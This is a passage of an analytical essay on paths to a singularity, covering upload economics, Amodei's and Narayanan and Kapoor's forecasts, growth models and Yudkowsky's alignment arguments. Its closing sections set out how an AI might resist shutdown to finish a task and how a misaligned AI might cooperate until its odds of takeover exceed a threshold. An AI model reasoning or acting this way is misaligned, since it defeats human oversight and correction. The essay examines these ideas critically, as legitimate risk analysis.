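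Caplan calculated that if each generation of uploads has only a 0.5% chance of taking humanity's property, the chance in one human year is about 40%, because uploads live so much faster than humans. This is correct for about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%, and a thousand years of upload experience could well contain that many. The 0.5% is invented, and the risk might fall as institutions settled down. But whatever the exact number, a society that is very stable from the uploads' point of view could still collapse within a few years of human time. Hanson accepts a version of this, writing that instability in the upload civilisation limits how long humans and slow retirees can expect to live.

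Caplan doesn't expect a revolt because he thinks employers would copy the most docile people, so uploads would serve humans faithfully and own nothing. That would make humans safer, but it would also make the uploads much easier to exploit.

### When copies act as one

Carl Shulman thinks that competition could produce superorganisms, groups of copies whose members willingly die for the group's shared aims. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that the market would favour such groups, which he considers more dangerous than a crowd of poor workers.

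The group's first advantage is that it can always use a mind at its best. People work badly when they are tired or bored, so the group saves a copy in peak condition, runs it for an hour, deletes it and starts a fresh one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. The group can also teach millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could even alter the emulated brains to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery. Most of those experiments would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and the method works only because the group can delete them. Individuals who wanted to stay alive would cost more, and with wages near subsistence, a small disadvantage could price them out of the market.

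The same loyalty would be valuable in war. Suppose a country can destroy its enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. For ordinary people this would be a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies. It might therefore regard the loss as no worse than its usual daily deletions and be far more willing to attack.

A government could also staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, and replace them with fresh copies before their opinions had time to change. It could have one official for every resident. Shulman thought this might make a cruel dictatorship permanent, but that copying and resetting people could also help keep the peace. Rival countries could form inspection teams with copies from each side, and reset the inspectors after each visit so that they took no secrets home. These teams could enforce limits on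 weapons, or on the competition that would otherwise push uploads towards ever less human values.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that groups must sacrifice a lot to maintain shared values. Copies that learn different jobs become different people, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned back into one mind. A group that keeps restarting one central copy therefore loses much innovation. Ordinary contracts can provide most of the same benefits, since an upload can agree before it exists that its life will end when its money runs out. In his view, Shulman had shown only that loyal groups might be somewhat larger than today's, and had given no reason to expect one to cover the world.

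Hanson's reply is convincing about the economy as a whole but less so about governments. A dictator's police force could trap the people of one country without being especially innovative or operating worldwide. Hanson's own book describes copies of the same person who trust each other more than family members do, and strong central rulers who can give trusted jobs to copies of themselves. People in such a country might be well fed and safe, but they would have lost the power to change its direction.

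### Whether it is safer for uploads to come first

Hanson assumed in 2016 that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when uploads arrived. That now looks very unlikely, because AI is so far ahead of brain emulation.

Hanson first gave his book at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raised the estimate to 80%, reasoning that uploads and advanced software would run on the same hardware and each would be better at some jobs. He thought most of his scenario would still apply even if working uploads earned only 10% of the world's income. He considered it crazy to expect one research team to discover a general AI that beats everything else at nearly all tasks.

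However, AI could take over most jobs without any such discovery, and uploads would have to compete with it on price. Schons estimates that the simplest human emulation would need about 20,000 of today's AI chips. At $2 an hour per chip, an hour of one person's thought would cost $40,000. That price would fall a thousandfold in about nine years if the cost of computing halved every eleven months, or in twenty years if it halved every two years. Uploads might therefore be affordable by the time anyone can make them. But cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too, and its designers can remove whatever a job doesn't need, while an emulated brain has to keep nearly everything.

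If uploads came first, they might make the arrival of superhuman AI safer. They would begin with human values, and their makers could choose to upload people with a long record of good judgment. Copies of the best safety researchers could then work on alignment at high speed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation is not a stable end state but may help people build safe AI. Hanson guesses that the age of uploads would last a year or two, which uploaded researchers would experience as one or two thousand years at the speed he considers typical.

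This plan depends heavily on who gets copied. Investors would choose uploads for their productivity, but a productive worker isn't necessarily someone to trust with enormous power. Small errors in an emulation could also change a person's character, much as drugs and illness do. Copies of AI researchers could also speed up the race to superhuman AI instead of making it safer.

Research towards uploads could do harm even if nobody completes one. Neuroscientists would probably work out how parts of the brain learn long before they could reproduce a whole person, and AI companies could use the discovery immediately. Their systems would gain some of the brain's abilities without any person's motives. Researchers who used machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would face a similar problem, because it is easier to train a system to perform well than to give it the values of the person it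 is copying. So far AI companies have needed little help from neuroscience, so I think the added danger is small at the field's present size. It would be larger if governments spent as much on uploads as companies now spend on AI.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than either of these risks. If superhuman AI arrives first and then helps to build uploads, its developers will already have succeeded or failed at aligning it. I expect the laboratory work to take at least a year even with its help. The first uploads would be few, expensive and probably not much faster than ordinary people, so they could do little to oversee far more numerous AI systems.

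Uploads could matter more if governments halted AI development before it reached that level. Suppose the halt has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. If uploads need another 30 years, the halt has only about a 4% chance of lasting until they arrive. That chance rises to 59% if existing AI can shorten the work to five years. Extra money for brain emulation would be useful mainly in this situation, and only if it made uploads arrive before the halt collapsed.

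### What an upload-led transition would need

Uploads could cause a singularity by 2076 only if AI stopped short of doing most human work, either because of a halt or because of some unexpected limit. The emulations would also have to learn and change as the original people would. Their makers would need to test this over months of experience, since a copy that seems normal for an hour could slowly become a different person.

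Hanson argues against delaying uploads. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so when the first uploads arrived, billions of copies could fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete. He would speed up research on how brain cells work, so that the last obstacle is a predictable one, such as the price of computers. But this research is also the part of the field most likely to help AI companies, so his advice is much safer during a halt in AI development than during a race.

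Most humans would benefit only if they owned part of the new economy, or had a legal claim on its income, before their wages disappeared. The copies would need protection from torture, theft and unwanted deletion, and enough pay to refuse bad work. Unlimited copying would keep pushing that pay down, so some authority would have to limit copying everywhere. Otherwise, production would move to wherever the limits were weakest. Hanson thinks a global limit is possible in principle but would require strong surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman's inspection teams could provide that surveillance, as long as ordinary people could still dismiss whoever controlled the teams.

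## Amodei's century of progress in a decade, and the case for slow diffusion

Uploads will probably come too late to start a singularity, so if one happens by mid-century, AI is the more likely cause. Such a singularity could be mild. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a period of five to ten years in which AI defeats most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to take several decades to transform the economy, however fast its abilities grow. Both sides accept that AI will run into bottlenecks, but they disagree about how much of the work the bottlenecks affect and how quickly AI can get round them.

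### A country of geniuses

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecast what would happen after "powerful AI" arrived. He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would use a computer as a remote employee does, work alone on a task for weeks, and direct laboratory robots or human assistants. It would also think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and its developers could run millions of copies. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026.

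As of December 2026, AI fits that description in parts of mathematics, but in most fields nobody can rely on it to complete a project that takes weeks, so Amodei's five to ten years have probably not started.

Amodei doesn't expect AI geniuses to transform the world in days, because he thinks that once intelligence is plentiful, progress will depend on whatever is still scarce. An air force that is short of planes likewise gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data doesn't exist, as in particle physics, where researchers have more theories than their accelerators can test. Laws and habits also slow progress, and an aligned AI would respect many of them.

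Other problems are chaotic, meaning small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. Greater intelligence can't change that or the laws of physics. But Amodei expects AI to loosen many of the other limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn. He also expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because a smarter system would face the same obstacles.

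### Biology at ten times the speed

Amodei makes his most detailed case about biology, a field he once worked in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests to Amodei that talent is scarcer than money or laboratory time. He thinks that with far more talent, the discoveries would come at least ten times as fast, and biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

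The CRISPR example looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time, since bacteria have thousands of odd features and most lead nowhere. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money and better staff for the next, so their repeated success isn't purely a sign of talent. Still, Amodei's argument requires only a tenfold gain from millions of tireless researchers. He is very sceptical of a hundredfold gain, because too many experiments would have to work first time.

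Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and weak effects do take more patients to detect. For a good chance of detecting an effect, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the effect relative to the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs 25. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks future drugs could take about a year from start to finish.

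But a trial also has to show that a drug is safe, and a more effective drug doesn't make that any quicker. However well the drug works, about 3,000 patients have to take it without suffering a particular side effect before doctors can be 95% sure that the side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000. The vaccine trials also finished quickly because the virus was so widespread that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to follow healthy people for many years, unless researchers find an early sign of the disease that they can measure instead.

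Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, and possibly reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, which is more than the hundred years of progress he predicts.

His boldest prediction is that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but admits that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, whereas another doubling would require slowing ageing. He also concedes that people might not know within the ten years whether attempts to slow it had worked.

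Amodei left mind uploading out of his forecast. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond the five to ten years he considers, even with powerful AI. This seems to conflict with his claim that neuroscience will also advance by up to a century in that time. Schons's dates for a human emulation, including the possible delays, run from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, so a century of progress should be enough. Either Amodei thinks uploading is much harder than Schons does, or he expects whole-brain scanning to speed up far less than the rest of neuroscience. The second explanation is plausible because scanning a human brain would require so many microscopes.

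### What the years might look like

Amodei gives no yearly timetable, but his estimates imply a rough order. In the first year or two after powerful AI arrived, most of the change would be in software, mathematics and the analysis of existing scientific data. A nurse or a bus driver might notice very little. New laboratory methods would follow, and by the third or fourth year many unusually effective drugs would be in trials. Most of the benefit to patients in rich countries would come in the second half of the decade. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

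He is less confident about economic growth. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would take sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes only about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The region's population is also growing by about 2.5% a year, so the ten-year figure would be about $9,700 per person, short of China's roughly $13,000.

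Amodei argues that people would keep their jobs at first. As long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, workers would spend their whole day on the other 10% and become more valuable. Everyone in a profession could do this only if customers wanted about ten times as much of what it produces. They might want ten times as much software, but probably not ten times as many tax returns. In the long run, Amodei expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he doesn't claim to know what should replace it.

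Amodei, who in 2026 called for AI development to slow down, never presented this future as the default. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy or peace, since it would also help dictators with propaganda and surveillance. A world that gained the medical advances he describes but lost its freedom would fail the last condition for a positive singularity.

OpenAI's Sam Altman describes a similar transition with fewer details and more confidence, and he attaches dates to some of his predictions. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already begun. He expects it to feel "impressive but manageable" because people quickly get used to each new ability and start to demand the next. In the 2030s, he expects people will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become extremely abundant.

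| Date | Altman's prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents do real cognitive work | True, but such agents already existed when he wrote |
| 2026 | AI works out novel insights | True, most clearly in mathematics |
| 2027 | Robots may do tasks in the real world | Not yet due |
| 2030 | One person gets far more done than in 2020 | Not yet due, though already true of many programmers |
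| 2035 | Perhaps the start of space colonisation, or fast links between brains and computers | Not yet due |

Altman's prediction for 2026 is the only one that has really been tested so far, and it was easily met. The one for 2027 will be harder to judge, because factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades. He presumably means robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs. He imagines that the first million humanoid robots could mine the materials, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more robots, which would remove many of the physical bottlenecks that Amodei expects AI to meet.

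Altman sets two conditions for a good outcome. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, and then superintelligence must become cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. The criticism is fair because a smooth curve of progress doesn't make either condition easier to meet, and Altman doesn't say how to meet them. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligent AI.

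### Why new technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, individuals choosing to use those products, and organisations and laws adapting, which is slower. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan gave programming as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Some people have adopted it to make simple apps, but a world where everybody has software made just for them would require much more adaptation.

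Each of these steps has its own speed limit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts chess with driving. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop because engineers have to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI in medicine, sometimes for good reason. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital would have been right to wait for independent results, even if that made it look slow.

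Electricity is the best-known historical case. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899, about twenty years after the first practical light bulbs, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor, which changed little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building and new habits.

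Narayanan and Kapoor think reports of AI's rapid spread confuse access with use. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

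These numbers are old, and AI has improved enormously since. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that better AI doesn't weaken their argument, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the costs of the delay are well known. Better equipment has existed for years, but there is no agreement on how to pay for it and switch over safely.

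Critics reply that AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to reorganise their work around electric motors, whereas AI might adapt to the way an office already works. AI can also help people redesign a workplace, which an electric motor could not do. New firms that start out with AI could take customers from slow ones, as Uber did from taxi companies. The critical essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that the effects of AI may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on a discussion forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually learns to do most human work. When machines replaced muscles, people turned to work that used their brains, and it isn't obvious what they would turn to next.

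Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly surpass people at most real-world tasks. They predict, for example, that it won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, because much of what decides an election is chance. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answered that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as possible. They replied that he had misunderstood them, because they were comparing AI with trained people using computers, not with unaided brains. Their reply works for elections but less well for designing a protein or a computer chip, where chance sets no similar limit and a good team with ordinary tools may still be far from the best possible answer.

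Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on supervising AI, both because badly controlled systems lose money and because the law should require it. Companies that found supervision expensive would be tempted to drop it, so this expectation is partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a prescription as much as a prediction, and they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

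### When nine-tenths of the work takes no time

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies to medicine too. Suppose a new drug takes 100 months to develop, with 90 months of design, analysis and paperwork and ten months of trials. Even if AI did the 90 months of work instantly, the trials would still take ten months, so development would be at most ten times faster. If AI did that work in nine months, the total would be 19 months, and development would be only about five times faster.

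If AI eliminates a share p of the time a process takes, the process runs 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Eliminating half of the time doubles the speed, and eliminating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Amodei's century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so for a single chain of discoveries, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time that biology takes. If half of that time went on waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover, the century of progress would take fifty years even if AI eliminated all the rest.

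The limit applies to how long each project takes, so with enough patients and clinics, a company could test a hundred drugs in the same ten months. Amodei thinks many of the important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. If he is right, total progress could speed up by more than any single project does. A country can't reform its health service this way, because it has only one to experiment on, and each change has to wait for the last one to settle.

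AI could also shrink or enlarge the last tenth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the final bottleneck, even if AI does 99% of everything else. On the simple formula, leaving 1% of the work to people still allows a hundredfold speed-up, far more than Amodei predicts. The argument is stronger if checking gets harder as AI produces more. A person who has to read ten times as many reports, each on a subject she understands less well, will soon be the slowest part of the process.

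### Forecasts for the whole economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to everything a country produces. Charles Jones, whose equation for research appears in many models of AI progress, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti divide the economy into tasks that depend on one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slowest of these tasks "weak links". They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution well below 1. If it is one half, for example, total output Y depends on the output of the separate tasks as follows:

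1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

If two tasks each produce 2, Y is 1. If a machine then makes the first task's output unlimited, that task's term falls to zero and Y only doubles, to 2.

The same formula shows how much an economy gains when one kind of work becomes free. If that work accounts for a share s of all income, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software of today's kind would make the country only about 2% richer. But AI can do more than today's software. If it could do unlimited amounts of the work that earns half of all income, output would double, and it would rise further as people moved into the remaining tasks.

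Jones and Tonetti tested the idea on American data since 1950. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes from shifting tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If companies had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the later growth in private-sector productivity (output beyond what extra workers and machines explain) would not have happened. The weakest part of the study is the list of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking an AI research tool, a step they call heroic.

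When they ran the model forward, economic growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continued the historical pattern. If AI instead made the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth kept accelerating until income became infinite around 2060, though the equations no longer apply by then. The difference depends on how fast AI automates the last few tasks, which nobody has measured.

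The results have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier draft in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. He expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

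Other forecasts differ even more widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought economic growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. The table adds the two productivity estimates to ordinary growth of 2% and shows how long the economy would take to double at each rate.

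| Forecast | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, next decade | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern, by 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Aghion and Bunel, next decade | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario, by 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Aschenbrenner, by 2030 | 30% | 2.6 years |

Acemoglu's estimate is the easiest to doubt now, because he made it before AI agents could do much work on their own. Aschenbrenner's would require factories, power stations and robots to multiply within about four years, which seems very unlikely even if AI keeps improving at its present speed. Jones thinks that growth could well accelerate but that the large gains will arrive late. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as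 in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of that essay, concludes that the effect on growth will be modest until the late 2030s or 2040s.

If robots never learn some essential physical jobs, growth could stay modest for much longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo to such jobs. In the extended model, human labour remains necessary as long as at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing power. Altman's self-building robots would have to overcome this obstacle.

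Slow diffusion wouldn't necessarily make AI safe. Jones warned in an earlier version of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. A chain fails if any one link breaks, so somebody with an AI that is superhuman only at hacking could do enormous damage to the financial system. Criminals also don't have to wait for a hospital's approval or a new building before they start using AI.

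### Which side the evidence of 2026 favours

Since 2023 mathematics has advanced at something like Amodei's pace, but it has almost none of the bottlenecks on his list. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or permits, and a computer can check many of the results. This progress shows how fast AI can go without outside constraints, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI will change hospitals. It does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there are few cognitive tasks at which AI can far outperform people. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, a claim that looks much weaker now that AI has roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic.

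Paid freelance work is a better test, because clients want a finished product. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Such a large rise in about a year undermines the idea that success on tests never carries over to ordinary work. But the model still failed on nearly 60% of projects, so a client would have to check everything. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because somebody has already written down what the client wants, while much of the knowledge inside a company is not written down.

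The effect on national productivity has been far smaller. In its magazine, the IMF (2025) described AI's contribution so far as modest and noted that some people already call this a "productivity paradox". American labour productivity grew by about 2% a year between 2017 and 2024, faster than in the previous five years, but most of that period came before AI agents were useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but so would people who think a boom is coming. When companies adopt a major new technology, they first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which the statistics mostly miss, and measured productivity rises only later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson with this "J-curve". Weak productivity figures in the early years are therefore poor evidence for either side. But if productivity is still growing at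 2% a year in the mid-2030s, the slow forecasts will look right.

It also matters whether AI raises productivity once or keeps raising it. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare it with the light bulb, whose productivity gains stopped growing once everybody had one, and with the microscope, which helped scientists keep making discoveries. An AI that only drafts emails would bring a one-time gain, like the light bulb. Amodei's forecast requires AI to keep contributing to discoveries, as the microscope did, and the results in mathematics suggest that it can, at least where experiments aren't necessary.

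Drug trial results can't yet show who is right, because Amodei's forecast starts only when powerful AI exists, and a drug that AI helped to design in early 2026 would normally still be years from approval. On present evidence, his tenfold speed-up seems plausible for biology that people can do at a computer or in an automated laboratory, but too optimistic for ageing, prevention and anything else whose effects take years to show up in the human body. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the spread of new treatments to poor countries, which depends on money and politics.

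The two forecasts are closer on timing than they first appear, because even slow diffusion over several decades from 2025 could transform the economy by roughly 2050 to 2076. Narayanan and Kapoor's version wouldn't be a singularity, because people would supervise the machines and have time to follow what was happening. Amodei's probably would be one for scientists and doctors, who could not keep up with a century of discoveries in ten years, even if daily life outside hospitals looked much the same. He thinks this pace is close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence.

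The number of highly effective new medicines approved each year would be a good test of who is right. If it isn't several times higher within about five years of powerful AI arriving, Amodei will have underestimated the bottlenecks.

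## Yudkowsky's requirement that superhuman AI share human goals

Amodei's scenario of a century of progress in a decade depends on millions of AI geniuses doing the work people give them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since 2001 that a singularity can't go well unless superhuman AI has goals that are good for people. In 2001 he described how to design such an AI, but he has become far more pessimistic, and in 2025 he published a book arguing that any superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

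### Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and don't harm them. The definition covers every AI that can make plans in the real world, however far beyond human level it goes. Designers therefore can't rely on the AI being too stupid to cause trouble or believing something false, because an AI that keeps improving will become smart enough to cause trouble and to discover the falsehood. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force, so people's safety would depend entirely on the AI's own goals.

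Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI's behaviour, so a Friendly AI would not need human emotions. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out and direct the cars accordingly. Its programmers would not have to foresee every situation, and it could act well even if one of them was wrong about the facts. Yudkowsky admitted he couldn't think of a real dispute this simple. People also disagree about what they want, and better information doesn't always settle those disagreements.

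### What people would want if they knew more

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to choose the goals. It suggested that the first superhuman AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the murder as something Fred really wants.

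The further the AI has to extrapolate, the less anyone should trust the result. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, how much they contradict each other, and how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. It would weigh the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, knowing that our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now but a fairly good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would have to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

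This proposal fits the idea that people should be better off by their own standards, but it fits less well with the idea that they should keep shaping their own future. Yudkowsky thought a human helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere. He didn't hold a superhuman AI to that limit, since a genie that warns someone and then grants their fatal wish has still killed them. But an AI that prevented everything people would later regret would make a great many of their decisions for them.

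People's wishes might also never converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. If learning changes people's goals that much, the goals they end up with could depend on what they learn first. Yudkowsky accepted that different possible future versions of the same person would probably design different AIs. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he also insisted that the AI's builders should not impose their own values.

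AI companies now have more modest aims. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tests whether its models follow its written principles, stay within their permissions and tell users when they have failed at a task. These aims are easier to check than an extrapolation of humanity's wishes, and they leave more decisions to people. They also leave more power with whoever gives the instructions, so an aligned AI could still serve a bad owner.

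Yudkowsky always worried more about getting any chosen goal into a machine without disaster than about choosing the goal. He wrote that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

### Why intelligence does not supply the goals

The argument that developers must deliberately give AI good goals begins with Hume's view, which Chalmers also favours, that a mind can have any goals however rational it is. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scoring rule, the program will use the same skill to lose as quickly as possible, and a better program would lose even faster.

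Very different goals can call for the same means. Suppose an AI needs twenty years to finish a project, and each year there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off. Its chance of finishing is then about 12%. Preventing the shutdown would make it about eight times as likely to succeed, so it would have a reason to do so even if it had no wish to survive for its own sake. More money and computing power would also help with almost any project. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that if a self-improving AI became too powerful to stop and its goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous for people.

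This argument doesn't show that disaster is likely. A mind could have any goals, but we can infer little from that about which goals training produces, because developers don't pick them at random. An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown may also have stronger reasons to accept it, for example if it cares about following instructions or its task ends on a set date.

The argument does show why good behaviour can be misleading. Suppose an AI values a future in which people stay in charge at *h*, a future it controls at *t*, and a failed takeover at zero. If a takeover attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the AI gains by trying only when *p* is greater than *h*/*t*. If *h* is half of *t*, it does better by cooperating when its chance of success is below 50%. It would then behave much like an aligned AI at 1% and at 40%, but very differently at 60%, even though its goals were the same.

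### The case that everyone dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, calls for an immediate halt to the development of superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Chalmers did, that developers can't write goals directly into a system that learns. Nobody can simply inspect the system to see which goals it has learned, either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to match the training only loosely. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that a superhuman AI with similarly unintended goals would use resources that people need to live, and that people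 couldn't stop it. Nobody would get a second try, because the first serious failure would kill those who could have learned from it.

The premise about training is largely right. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because developers can examine a model, change its training and try again, whereas nobody checked what creatures wanted as they evolved. A mismatch in goals also need not be fatal, since people who like sweeteners still eat food.

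Whether the AI would win depends on how far ahead of everything else it is. An AI that went from human level to far beyond it in a week might face no serious opposition. One that was only slightly ahead would have to deal with other AI systems, monitoring software and people who were already suspicious. The claim that there is no second try applies only to a system capable of killing everyone. Weaker systems can fail first in ways that people survive and study.

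The claim in the book's title requires near certainty at every step of the argument. If the argument has four steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 66% chance. At 70% each, it has a 24% chance. These are not estimates of the total risk, because disaster could also happen without one of the steps. Even a 24% chance of extinction would be an excellent reason not to build superhuman AI, so the case for caution doesn't depend on the title being right.

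### Understanding people without acting on it

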